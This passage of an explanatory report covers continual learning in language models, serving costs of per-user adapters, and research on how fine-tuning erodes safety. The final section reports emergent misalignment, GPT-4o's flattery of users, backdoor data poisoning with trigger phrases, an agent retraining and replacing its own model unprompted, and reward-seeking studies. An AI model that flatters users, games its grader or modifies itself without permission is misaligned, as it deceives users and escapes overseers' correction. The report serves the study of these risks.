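By the end of training, the model has lost 15 points on task 1 and 6 on task 2, so backward transfer is −10.5. Just before training on task 2, the model scored 5 points higher on that task than the original model did. Just before training on task 3, it scored 6 points higher on that one, so forward transfer is 5.5. A method that never changes the model scores zero on both measures, so they are only informative alongside accuracy on the current task.

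The eight methods differ in what they change and what they pass on:

| Method | What it does at each stage | What the next stage inherits |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best | The prompt |
| ACE | Adds advice to a written playbook and removes some | The playbook |
| SFT | Trains the model on correct answers | All weights |
| SDFT | Self-distillation, with the previous stage's model as teacher | All weights |
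| GRPO | Reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each problem | All weights |
| SDPO | Trains the model to prefer higher-scoring answers to lower-scoring ones | All weights |
| Cartridges | Condenses source material into a small trained key-value cache | Nothing, since each new cache starts from scratch |
| In-Place TTT | Rewrites fast weights while reading, then resets them | A further-trained checkpoint |

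The paper's SDPO results are not evidence about self-distillation if the team ran the method described in the appendix. The paper calls SDPO "sequential DPO", and the appendix describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the paper cites *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* for SDPO, which uses the name for a different method, and elsewhere groups SDPO with self-distillation.

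Training was also brief. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO each made one pass through 500 examples per stage, or about 16 steps. SFT used a lower learning rate than the others because it collapsed at higher ones. A method may therefore have done poorly because it had too little training, not because weights are the wrong place to store what it was learning.

### Three unrelated tasks

In the first setting, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then biology questions. GEPA learned fastest. Its accuracy on finance rose by almost 40 percent during the finance stage, but it lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-Place TTT showed no steady improvement.

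A developer could easily have prevented GEPA's fall, which looks like forgetting, by saving the finance prompt and reusing it for finance questions. The comparison shows that continually rewriting one set of instructions is a bad way to learn several jobs. It does not test the kind of memory that defenders of external memory usually propose, because the protocol requires each method to carry forward a single prompt or playbook, and none of the eight methods searches stored notes for those relevant to a question.

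The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt written for multiple-choice biology could easily make the model answer a finance question in the wrong format, even if the model could still do the calculation.

### Changed facts on Wikipedia

In the second setting, the model had to learn facts that changed between four copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, while keeping facts that had stayed the same. The scoring used F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's words that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave):

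$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model gives "Buenos Aires Province", precision is ⅔, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. In the main test, an answer with an F1 of at least 0.5 counted as correct. The paper's "F1" scores are therefore the share of answers that met this threshold.

Under SDFT, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over the three stages. The paper calls this "catastrophic memorizing", a failure to replace an outdated belief without disturbing others, and attributes it to SDFT blending new facts with earlier beliefs. GEPA had the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA also had an advantage because it selected prompts by their scores on the validation facts. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts and did less damage to unchanged ones.

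The most striking result disappears in a cleaner version of the test, which is in the paper's appendix. Many of the original "changes" were only edits to formatting or to lists. One question, for example, asked for São Paulo's twin city, although São Paulo has several. For the cleaner version, the team kept only kinds of facts with one clear answer, used a language model to remove trivial edits, and gave partial credit. On this version, SDFT did not harm recall of unchanged facts, but neither SDFT nor SFT learned the new ones. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's baseline without training.

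So the fall from 0.30 to 0.15 is poor evidence that self-distillation damages old beliefs, but the cleaner test suggests that a few steps of training are a weak way to update facts. With more thorough training, Shenfeld and colleagues' model learned about recent disasters, but those facts were new and did not have to replace an existing belief.

### A weak signal in company filings

The third setting used 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to their financial regulator. The model read a filing and predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year of filings at a time, from 2015 to 2020. The original model was right about half the time, roughly what chance would give.

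SDFT's accuracy stayed near 50 percent on past years but rose to about 62 percent on future years. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that GRPO often reinforced the wrong answer. ACE did better on past years but failed on future ones.

The 62 percent score could be due to chance. The last future score can cover only 2020, for which the test had 50 filings, so 62 percent is about 31 correct predictions. Coin flips would score at least that well about 6 percent of the time, and the team tested eight methods, which makes it more likely that one would score this high by luck. Cartridges were steadier, at 55 to 58 percent on both past and future years. They keep the model's weights fixed and store what was learned in a cache that works like a compressed context, so this setting does not clearly favour changing the weights either.

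The prompts in this experiment failed because GEPA did not find useful advice. It wrote general rules of financial analysis, which lowered accuracy on later years. Yet the team found that reading only certain sections of each filing would have made money before the pandemic. GEPA did not extract this rule from the examples, though a prompt could have stated it in one sentence.

### Chains of actions in an email app

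In the last setting, an agent worked through a chain of connected steps in a copy of Gmail. For example, it might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email. Software checked the state of the app after each step, and the chain counted as a success only if every step succeeded.

This was the clearest success for written notes. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reviewed its attempts after every five chains and added advice to an ACE playbook. Its success rate on three-step chains rose from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. But the team kept no separate chains for testing the playbook, so some of the advice may have been about chains that were also in the test.

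Changing weights also worked for the 8-billion-weight model, which could not complete any chain of three or more steps on its own. With an adapter trained on successful attempts by larger models, it completed 40.0 percent of three-step chains, 20.0 percent of five-step chains and 6.7 percent of ten-step chains. The two results do not allow a fair comparison of text and weights, because the models differed in size and the smaller one learned from over a thousand of a teacher's successes on three-step chains alone.

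The researchers also tested whether a longer context helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can read a million tokens, completed 47 percent of one-step Gmail chains and 7 percent of three-step ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, which can read only 128,000, completed 70 percent and 30 percent. The paper concludes that agents have trouble using a long record of their actions, however much of it fits in the context. But errors also accumulate. If each step succeeds 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a three-step chain succeeds 34 percent of the time and a five-step chain 17 percent. DeepSeek completed 23 percent of five-step chains, so the Gmail decline could occur without any failure of memory.

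### Learning in text and weights together

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, combine GEPA with reinforcement learning. They call the prompts "fast weights", but these are ordinary text and separate from the fast weights of test-time training. Their method, Fast-Slow Training or FST, repeats a short cycle:

1. GEPA uses the current model's attempts, and written criticism of them by another model, to produce four or eight good prompts.
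2. The model attempts each problem several times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning compares all the attempts at a problem and strengthens whatever did better than average.
4. After six such weight updates, GEPA revises the prompts for the new model.

The model can learn from the text of an error message as well as from a score. In a puzzle where the original model almost never found a path through a network, reinforcement learning alone made no progress for about 250 steps. With FST, the criticism showed where a path had gone wrong, and the model began to earn rewards around step 50.

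On more realistic tasks, FST matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many steps for predicting the output of code and for checking claims against several documents. For mathematics, reinforcement learning alone took 1.4 times as many steps as FST. These steps are weight updates and don't include the computing needed to search for prompts. At the same level of reward, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70 percent lower, which should mean less forgetting, based on Shenfeld and colleagues' findings.

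FST also left the model better able to learn the next task. In one continuous run, the task changed every 200 steps. On the second task, predicting the output of code, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5 percent to a peak of 21.1 percent, while FST reached 39.8 percent. In another experiment, a model first trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone fell to about zero on the fact-checking task and stayed there, while a model first trained with FST learned the task about as well as the original model did.

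Tiwari and colleagues tested the new weights and new prompts separately to see where the improvement was stored. On fact-checking, the new weights alone scored 11.6 percent and the new prompts alone 10.6 percent, but together they scored 21.2 percent. In mathematics, almost all of the rise from 20.0 to 47.2 percent came from the weights. The mathematics model was worse at following instructions, which may partly explain why prompts helped it so little.

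### Where to store what a model learns

Both comparisons mostly used models with 8 billion weights, and the Berkeley team switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. No public comparison of this kind seems to exist for a leading 2026 model. Larger models are usually better at using examples and instructions in their context, so the small-model results probably understate how well notes can work.

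A fact that changes on a known date, such as who runs a company, is better kept in context than in the weights. A developer can correct one entry without affecting anything else, and the model can look it up. The same applies to a user's preferences and a particular app's quirks, if someone can write them down and the system can find the note when it is needed.

Changing the weights works better when the model needs a skill that it lacks and that a short description could not teach. The mathematics result is the best evidence for this. Weight changes are also a natural way to learn a pattern that appears only faintly across thousands of examples, but the experiment with company filings was too small to show that they work better for this.

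An agent that starts a new job usually needs both kinds of learning. It has to get better at the work, which favours weight changes, and learn the company's names, rules and current projects, which are easier to keep in text. A sensible system would probably store new information as text first and later move whatever proved generally useful into the weights, much as the hippocampus is thought to train the cortex. That transfer is still difficult. When Tiwari and colleagues used simple distillation to move the benefit of their prompts into the weights, the model's performance levelled off lower than with FST.

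## The computing cost of continuous updates

Keeping a lesson in text takes a little storage and some extra context. Keeping it in the weights can take much more computing resources, because providers normally run one copy of a model for many people at once, and people can't share a copy if each person's weights are different.

### Why one frozen copy is cheap to serve

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. If only one user is waiting, the chip reads each weight for a single multiplication and addition. If 40 users are waiting, it can read each weight once and use it for all 40, which is called batching.

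The *All About Transformer Inference* chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* calculates how large a batch must be to use a chip's full arithmetic capacity. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token in the batch requires two operations per weight, so a batch of B tokens gives the chip B operations for every byte it reads. Google's TPU v5e can do 197 trillion operations per second but read only 820 billion bytes per second. The ratio is 240, so the batch needs about 240 tokens. A long prompt can supply that many by itself, but the model generates a reply one token at a time. Generating a reply for a single user therefore uses less than half a percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity, so an efficient batch needs many users.

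Users share the weights but not their key-value caches. The shortest possible time for one step, in which each of n users gets one token, is therefore

$$t = \frac{n \times \text{cache size} + \text{weight size}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

until the batch is large enough for arithmetic to become the limit. How To Scale Your Model applies this reasoning to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that take up 140 GB. Sixteen v5e chips have 256 GB of memory, which leaves room for 43 conversations of 8K tokens each. By the formula, a step takes 10.9 milliseconds for one user and 19.5 milliseconds for all 43. At the textbook's price of $1.20 per chip per hour, a million tokens cost about $58 with one user and $2.40 with 43. The textbook warns that real systems probably achieve about half the ideal throughput, but the gap would still be large.

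*Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that when contexts are short, shrinking the batch below its best size raises the cost of each token without making replies faster, because the chip still has to read all the weights.

### What a learning step adds

For a model with N weights, producing a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes about 6N. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives both figures. The forward pass multiplies and adds once per weight, which makes 2N. The backward pass needs two more calculations of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. (Both figures leave out the work of comparing tokens in attention, which becomes as large as everything else at about 65,000 tokens for a model like Llama 3 70B.)

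If a user reads and writes 10,000 tokens a day, training a 70-billion-weight model once on all of them takes 4.2 quadrillion operations. A v5e chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish in 53 seconds, at a cost of less than two cents. Better learning methods, such as self-distillation and reinforcement learning, cost more.

Memory is a bigger problem. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way to divide training memory among chips, counts 16 bytes per weight for training with Adam, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same figure:

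| Stored for each weight | Bytes | For 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient, at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| More precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Training keeps a precise copy of the weights because the updates are tiny. Standard 16-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding would erase an update of 0.0001.

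Serving the model takes at least nine v5e chips, and training it in full takes at least 70, not counting the intermediate values used in the backward pass. Those 70 chips could do the arithmetic for one user's day in under a second. But if each user had a separate model, the system would first have to load that user's 1.1 TB. Loading it over a 10 GB-per-second link would take almost two minutes, and saving the result would take just as long.

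Storing a full copy of the model for each of a million users would take 140 petabytes for the weights alone, or over 1,100 petabytes with everything needed to continue training. Storing a 0.2 GB adapter for each user instead would take 200 terabytes, 1/700 of the space needed for the full weights.

### Serving and training adapters

An adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adds a small correction. In LoRA, the most common kind, each weight matrix W becomes

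$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows, which is the adapter's rank. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it has only 131,000. Adding one to every attention and feedforward matrix in Llama 3 70B takes about 104 million weights, or 0.2 GB.

Users with different adapters can still share a batch. For user u's current activity x, the layer computes

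$$y = Wx + \gamma B_u(A_u x)$$

so the chip reads W once for everybody and a small A and B for each person. In the 16-chip example, adapters would reduce the number of users who fit from 43 to 40 and raise the cost from $2.40 to $2.60 per million tokens. Real systems lose more than this because many small, separate multiplications use a chip less efficiently than one large one.

Common serving programs already work this way, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. *MinT* (2026) describes a system that keeps all its adapters in storage and only those in use in the chips' memory. Its developers at Mind Lab created and checked a catalogue of a million adapter versions, which is good evidence that a provider could store and track that many. Serving them to a million people at once would be much harder.

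Training an adapter also takes less computation. The backward pass must still carry the error through the whole model, but it can skip the gradients of the fixed weights. That leaves about 4N of the 6N operations, which matches the 67 percent in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results. The memory saving is larger, since training a 104-million-weight adapter adds only 1.7 GB to the fixed model's 140 GB. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) reports training an adapter for Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model, with reinforcement learning on about a tenth of the usual GPU budget.

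### What fits in an adapter

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The two learned equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA learned more slowly when a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The lab attributes this to how little information a reward carries. If each attempt supplies one bit, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about three million weights.

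Mind Lab's results for very small adapters are less encouraging. In 216 reinforcement learning runs with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, rank-32 adapters gained 9 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the batch size. The average change for rank-1 adapters ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.5, although the best individual runs did about as well as those with larger adapters. The difference between the labs may come from tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tried many learning rates and compared the best results, whereas Mind Lab used one fixed recipe, as a service with a million users would have to. Better starting values made Mind Lab's rank-1 adapters reliable, so their small size was probably not the main problem.

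An adapter's size limits how many facts it can hold. In 263 runs, Mind Lab had adapters memorise invented records and then tested their recall. Recall was nearly perfect up to about one token per thousand adapter weights and collapsed above about one per hundred. At one token per thousand weights, a 0.2 GB adapter could reliably hold about 100,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of what a new employee might hear and read in six months. Mind Lab therefore recommends keeping facts in searchable notes and using adapters for skills. In its skills test, a rank-32 adapter raised a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average score on simulated household tasks from 65 to 85 percent.

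An adapter is also a correction to one particular set of weights. When the provider replaces the underlying model, the old adapters may no longer work properly, and the provider would have to train new ones for every user. To do that, it would need to keep the data it used to train each adapter.

δ-mem, which *On the Scaling of PEFT* also describes, avoids the backward pass during use. It gives a frozen model a small matrix, updates the matrix by the delta rule as the model reads, and uses it to adjust attention. δ-mem raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average score on a set of memory and reasoning tests from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, with only 0.12 percent as many trained weights as the model has. The matrix has a fixed size, so a system could save one per user with little storage, but the matrix has the same limits as other fast weights.

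### How much space human-rate learning would take

At Landauer's two bits per second, a person takes in about 115,000 bits in 16 waking hours. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 16}{3.6} = 32{,}000 \text{ weights per day}$$

At two bytes each, that is 64 kilobytes. A 0.2 GB adapter would take almost nine years to fill.

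Both inputs are uncertain. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, considers Landauer's estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. The team measured how much better than chance each model predicted its training data, and added data until this total stopped rising. It levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier research at 2 to 4 bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 with a different kind of random data. Even at 0.78 bits per weight and ten times Landauer's rate, storing a day's learning would take about 1.5 million weights, or 3 megabytes.

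Mind Lab's adapters stored far less per weight than this. A token from Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most 17 bits, so one token per thousand weights is at most 0.017 bits per weight. At that density, a 0.2 GB adapter could reliably hold only about two weeks of human learning, and a year's worth would take 5 GB, or several times that if the tokens carried less information. Even that is a small amount to store, so storage space does not prevent models from learning at a human rate.

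The comparison leaves out how the information gets into the weights. Landauer's subjects usually studied the material briefly, whereas Morris and colleagues trained their models until the models could store no more. It also treats learning as filling empty space, although new learning can disturb what a network has already learned. A count of bits is also a poor measure of skill. At 3.6 bits each, 3.5 million weights could hold the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for an adult's knowledge of a language, but no model that small uses English nearly as well as an adult.

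### Moving weights and using energy

In a brain, a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to the passing signal, so the brain can use and change that strength without fetching it from a separate memory. Ordinary chips separate memory from arithmetic, and moving data between them takes time and energy. Batching compensates by using each weight many times whenever it is fetched, which is possible only if many users need the same weights.

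Giving each person a private copy of a model takes much more power than sharing one copy. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 GB of memory, can draw 700 watts. A private copy of a 70-billion-weight model needs at least two H100s, which can draw 1,400 watts for one person. Four H100s can hold a shared copy and 67 conversations of 8K tokens, which comes to about 42 watts per person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The chip figures leave out cooling and the rest of the server, and a brain does much more than hold a conversation, but most of the apparent difference in power between a brain and a model comes from giving one person a whole copy.

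Some experimental hardware can update weights where they are stored. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, stores connection strengths next to the circuits that act as its neurons, and can change them using three-factor rules like those proposed for synapses. Hala Point, which Intel built in 2024 from 1,152 of these chips, has up to 128 billion connections and draws at most 2,600 watts. In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University demonstrated a chip that stores weights as the electrical resistance of tiny devices called memristors and adjusts the weights as it learns.

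Demonstrations of learning on such hardware have involved much smaller tasks than training a large language model. Local learning rules suit these chips because each connection needs only nearby signals, and perhaps a shared reward, to update. Gradient descent also has to carry errors back through every layer, but no local rule is known to train large language models as well. No two analogue devices are exactly alike, so weights learned on one analogue chip may not work as well on another, whereas a digital checkpoint can run on a thousand identical chips.

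### One shared model, one per organisation or one per user

Suppose a service has a million users in 10,000 organisations of 100 people. At busy times, ten people in each organisation use the model at once. Each user responds to 50 suggested edits a day, and the service learns from those responses. Detecting an improvement as small as the one Cursor reported takes about 15,000 edits from each of the two model versions being compared, or 30,000 in all.

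| | One shared model | One per organisation | One per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies of a 70-billion-weight model | 140 GB | 1.4 petabytes | 140 petabytes |
| Users per batch on 16 chips | 43 | 10 | 1 |
| Cost per million tokens | $2.40 | $6.80 | $58 |
| Time to collect 30,000 edits | About a minute | 6 days | 600 days |

A shared model that learns from everyone, as Cursor's does, needs by far the least computing, and it gets enough feedback to distinguish improvement from noise. It is also the least personal, because people want different things and one user's correction has almost no influence on the average. Something one customer taught the model could also appear in another customer's answers.

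Giving each organisation its own model keeps its code and documents separate from everyone else's. Colleagues also need many of the same lessons, so one person's correction is likely to help the others. A large company could send enough requests to fill its own batches and afford a full copy of the model, while a small one would probably need an adapter.

With adapters, a model for each user would take little more computing to run than a shared one, but 600 days is far too long to wait for evidence that an update helped. A personal model would have to learn from written corrections or other signals richer than whether an edit survives, or accept weaker evidence. A provider could combine the two designs by training the shared weights on lessons that hold for everyone and using adapters for an organisation's working methods or a user's habits.

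Separate models also multiply the cost of testing. If a test has 1,000 problems and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, one run costs about $5 at the adapter price. A provider with one shared model pays this once per update. With a million personal adapters, it would pay over $5 million for each round of updates. Testing an adapter after each day's training would cost about 400 times as much as the training.

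## Whether safety training survives further learning

Refusing dangerous requests is one of the abilities a model can lose through later learning, because safety training and later updates change the same weights. Providers often add separate filters, but the model's own refusal depends on the probabilities it assigns to possible replies. Safety training makes a reply to a request for a bomb recipe far more likely to open with "I can't help with that" than with the first step of the recipe. An update meant to improve medical answers can shift those probabilities too. The shift won't show up in the training loss unless the new data include dangerous requests.

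The correction an adapter adds can also weaken refusals, but a provider can remove the adapter.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on as few as ten harmful examples could stop it from refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, with nothing harmful in them, also weakened refusals.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked which harmless examples do the damage. For each example, they measured the size of the gradient:

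$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta_0) \rVert$$

Here θ₀ is the original weights, xᵢ the question and yᵢ the answer. A large Gᵢ means that training on the example would change the weights a lot. The team fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, choosing the examples in different ways. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge its responses.

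| Examples used for fine-tuning | Unsafe responses, Qwen2.5 7B | Unsafe responses, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The most damaging examples were about ordinary subjects and had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. Chat models usually write long answers, so they assign a low probability to a one-word answer, and training on one produces a large gradient.

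Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Their evidence is modest. The fine-tuned models ended up slightly closer to the versions without safety training, but the gradients pointed in that direction only weakly, and only in the last layer. A simpler possibility is that training on terse answers teaches a model to answer immediately, which leaves less room for a refusal.

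The team also measured how far the weights could move in random directions before refusals failed. Other researchers had found that small random changes to a safety-trained model's weights make little difference, but that its refusals collapse abruptly beyond a certain distance. They call the region within that distance a safety basin. Abilities such as mathematics decline gradually. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients shrank the basin considerably. If larger models have a similar boundary, a continuously updated model could keep passing safety tests as its weights moved towards the edge, then lose its refusals within a few updates.

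### Choosing which examples to learn from

Bach and colleagues used their finding to design a training method that protects safety. The method drops examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, computes a gradient for each remaining example, and trains only on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, about a fifth of the batch. They tested it by training adapters for three models on four datasets in succession, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, averaged over the four stages.

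| Protection | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Methods designed to prevent general forgetting did not reliably protect refusals. Elastic weight consolidation halved the damage on one model and barely helped on the other two. O-LoRA, which keeps each task's adapter at right angles to earlier ones, came closest to the new method, but on Qwen2.5 it lowered average task accuracy from 59.1 to 55.7 percent. Selecting by gradient lowered accuracy by no more than 0.1 points on any model and improved it on both Qwen models.

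The protection is only partial. After fine-tuning on only four datasets, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 still gave about five times as many unsafe responses as before.

The method also needs 51 percent more computation, which would raise the cost of training a 70-billion-weight model on one user's day of text from under two cents to under three. A more serious drawback may be that it skips examples with large gradients. A large gradient often means that the model was badly wrong, so the model could miss the corrections it most needs. Bach and colleagues' test datasets contained thousands of similar examples, so losing some of them was harmless, but a user may correct a particular mistake only once.

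### Limiting changes to weights and activations

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, keep all the examples and restrict what they can change. Before fine-tuning, the team runs the model on harmful prompts that it correctly refuses and records what goes into the last matrix, W, of selected feedforward layers. If X holds those recorded inputs, a change ΔW leaves the layer's output on them untouched as long as

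$$\Delta W\,X = 0$$

The method enforces this approximately by multiplying each update by a fixed matrix Π, which removes the part that would affect the recorded inputs. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts only ever use the first. Π then sets the first column of every update to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

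The layer can still learn through its second input, while its response to the harmful prompts stays the same.

The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. Other weights in the network remain free to change, so after some training a harmful prompt may reach the layer in a different form. Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty on changes in the model's activations, the temporary values it computes for a prompt:

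$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert z_b - z_b^{0}\rVert^2$$

For each of B harmful prompts, z_b holds the current values of 100 features associated with refusing, and z_b⁰ holds their values in the original model. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into many components, few of which are active at once.

After fine-tuning on film reviews, news stories or school mathematics, the models responded to unseen harmful prompts as follows:

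| Model | Unsafe responses, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe responses, joint limits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5% | 24.2% |

Average accuracy on the new tasks stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. This is a large improvement, but the results don't show how much of the original safety remained because they don't include the models' scores before fine-tuning.

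Peng and colleagues argue that limiting only the weights or only the activations is not enough. Their comparison supports this for three of the models, but on Mistral, limiting the weights alone gave 19.3 percent unsafe responses, compared with 23.8 percent for limiting both.

The method adds little training time. On a single Nvidia A800 chip, one pass through the data took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42. The preparation took about seven hours, mostly to train the autoencoder, but it is needed only once for each original model. The developer also needs a collection of harmful prompts. The method therefore protects the kinds of refusal those prompts cover, and it offers no obvious protection for honesty or resistance to flattery. Peng and colleagues tested separate fine-tuning runs, not a long succession of them.

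### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways that have no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

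A control experiment suggests that the apparent purpose of the code mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class, training on the same code did not have this effect. One interpretation is that the examples without such a reason strengthened a general tendency to act like a malicious assistant, because such a tendency explains deliberately bad code better than any narrower habit.

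Other teams have reproduced the effect with different data and models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models as small as half a billion weights on bad medical advice, and found that a rank-1 adapter was enough. The small adapters that would make personal models affordable can therefore change a model's character broadly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which training on open cheating on tests also made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting partly remedies this by adding an instruction during training that permits the cheating, so that the model does not learn it as disobedience. Højmark and colleagues note that it can still leave unwanted effects. Loopholes like those in Composer's reward are therefore more serious in a system that learns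 from use, because a habit of gaming one measure might spread to other behaviour.

### Flattering users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version.

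Flattery raises approval, so the ratings that caused the fault also made the update look successful. A system that kept updating itself on those ratings would have received no signal to correct the fault. Complaints from outside the training process led OpenAI to intervene, and it could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Hostile users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of the risks of learning from the public. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume, because it posted some of the worst messages when users told it to repeat them.

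Experiments on data poisoning provide better evidence. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data containing planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

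If the number of malicious examples needed stays roughly constant as training data grows, a service can't rely on its many honest users to dilute an attack. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and more complicated ones may take more examples. An attacker who contributes text that a model learns to imitate also has more control than one who can only rate the model's own answers.

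Peng and colleagues tested a cruder attack by mixing openly harmful examples into the film reviews. When these examples made up 5 percent of the data, Llama 2 gave unsafe responses to 72.7 percent of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.5 percent after fine-tuning with the joint limits. At 50 percent, the figures were 82.0 and 30.8 percent. The limits helped a great deal, but an attacker planting a hidden trigger would use examples that are harder to recognise.

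AI agents may also start an update themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's behaviour. A model might get high scores by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

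The team separated them by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and fine-tuned the copies on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

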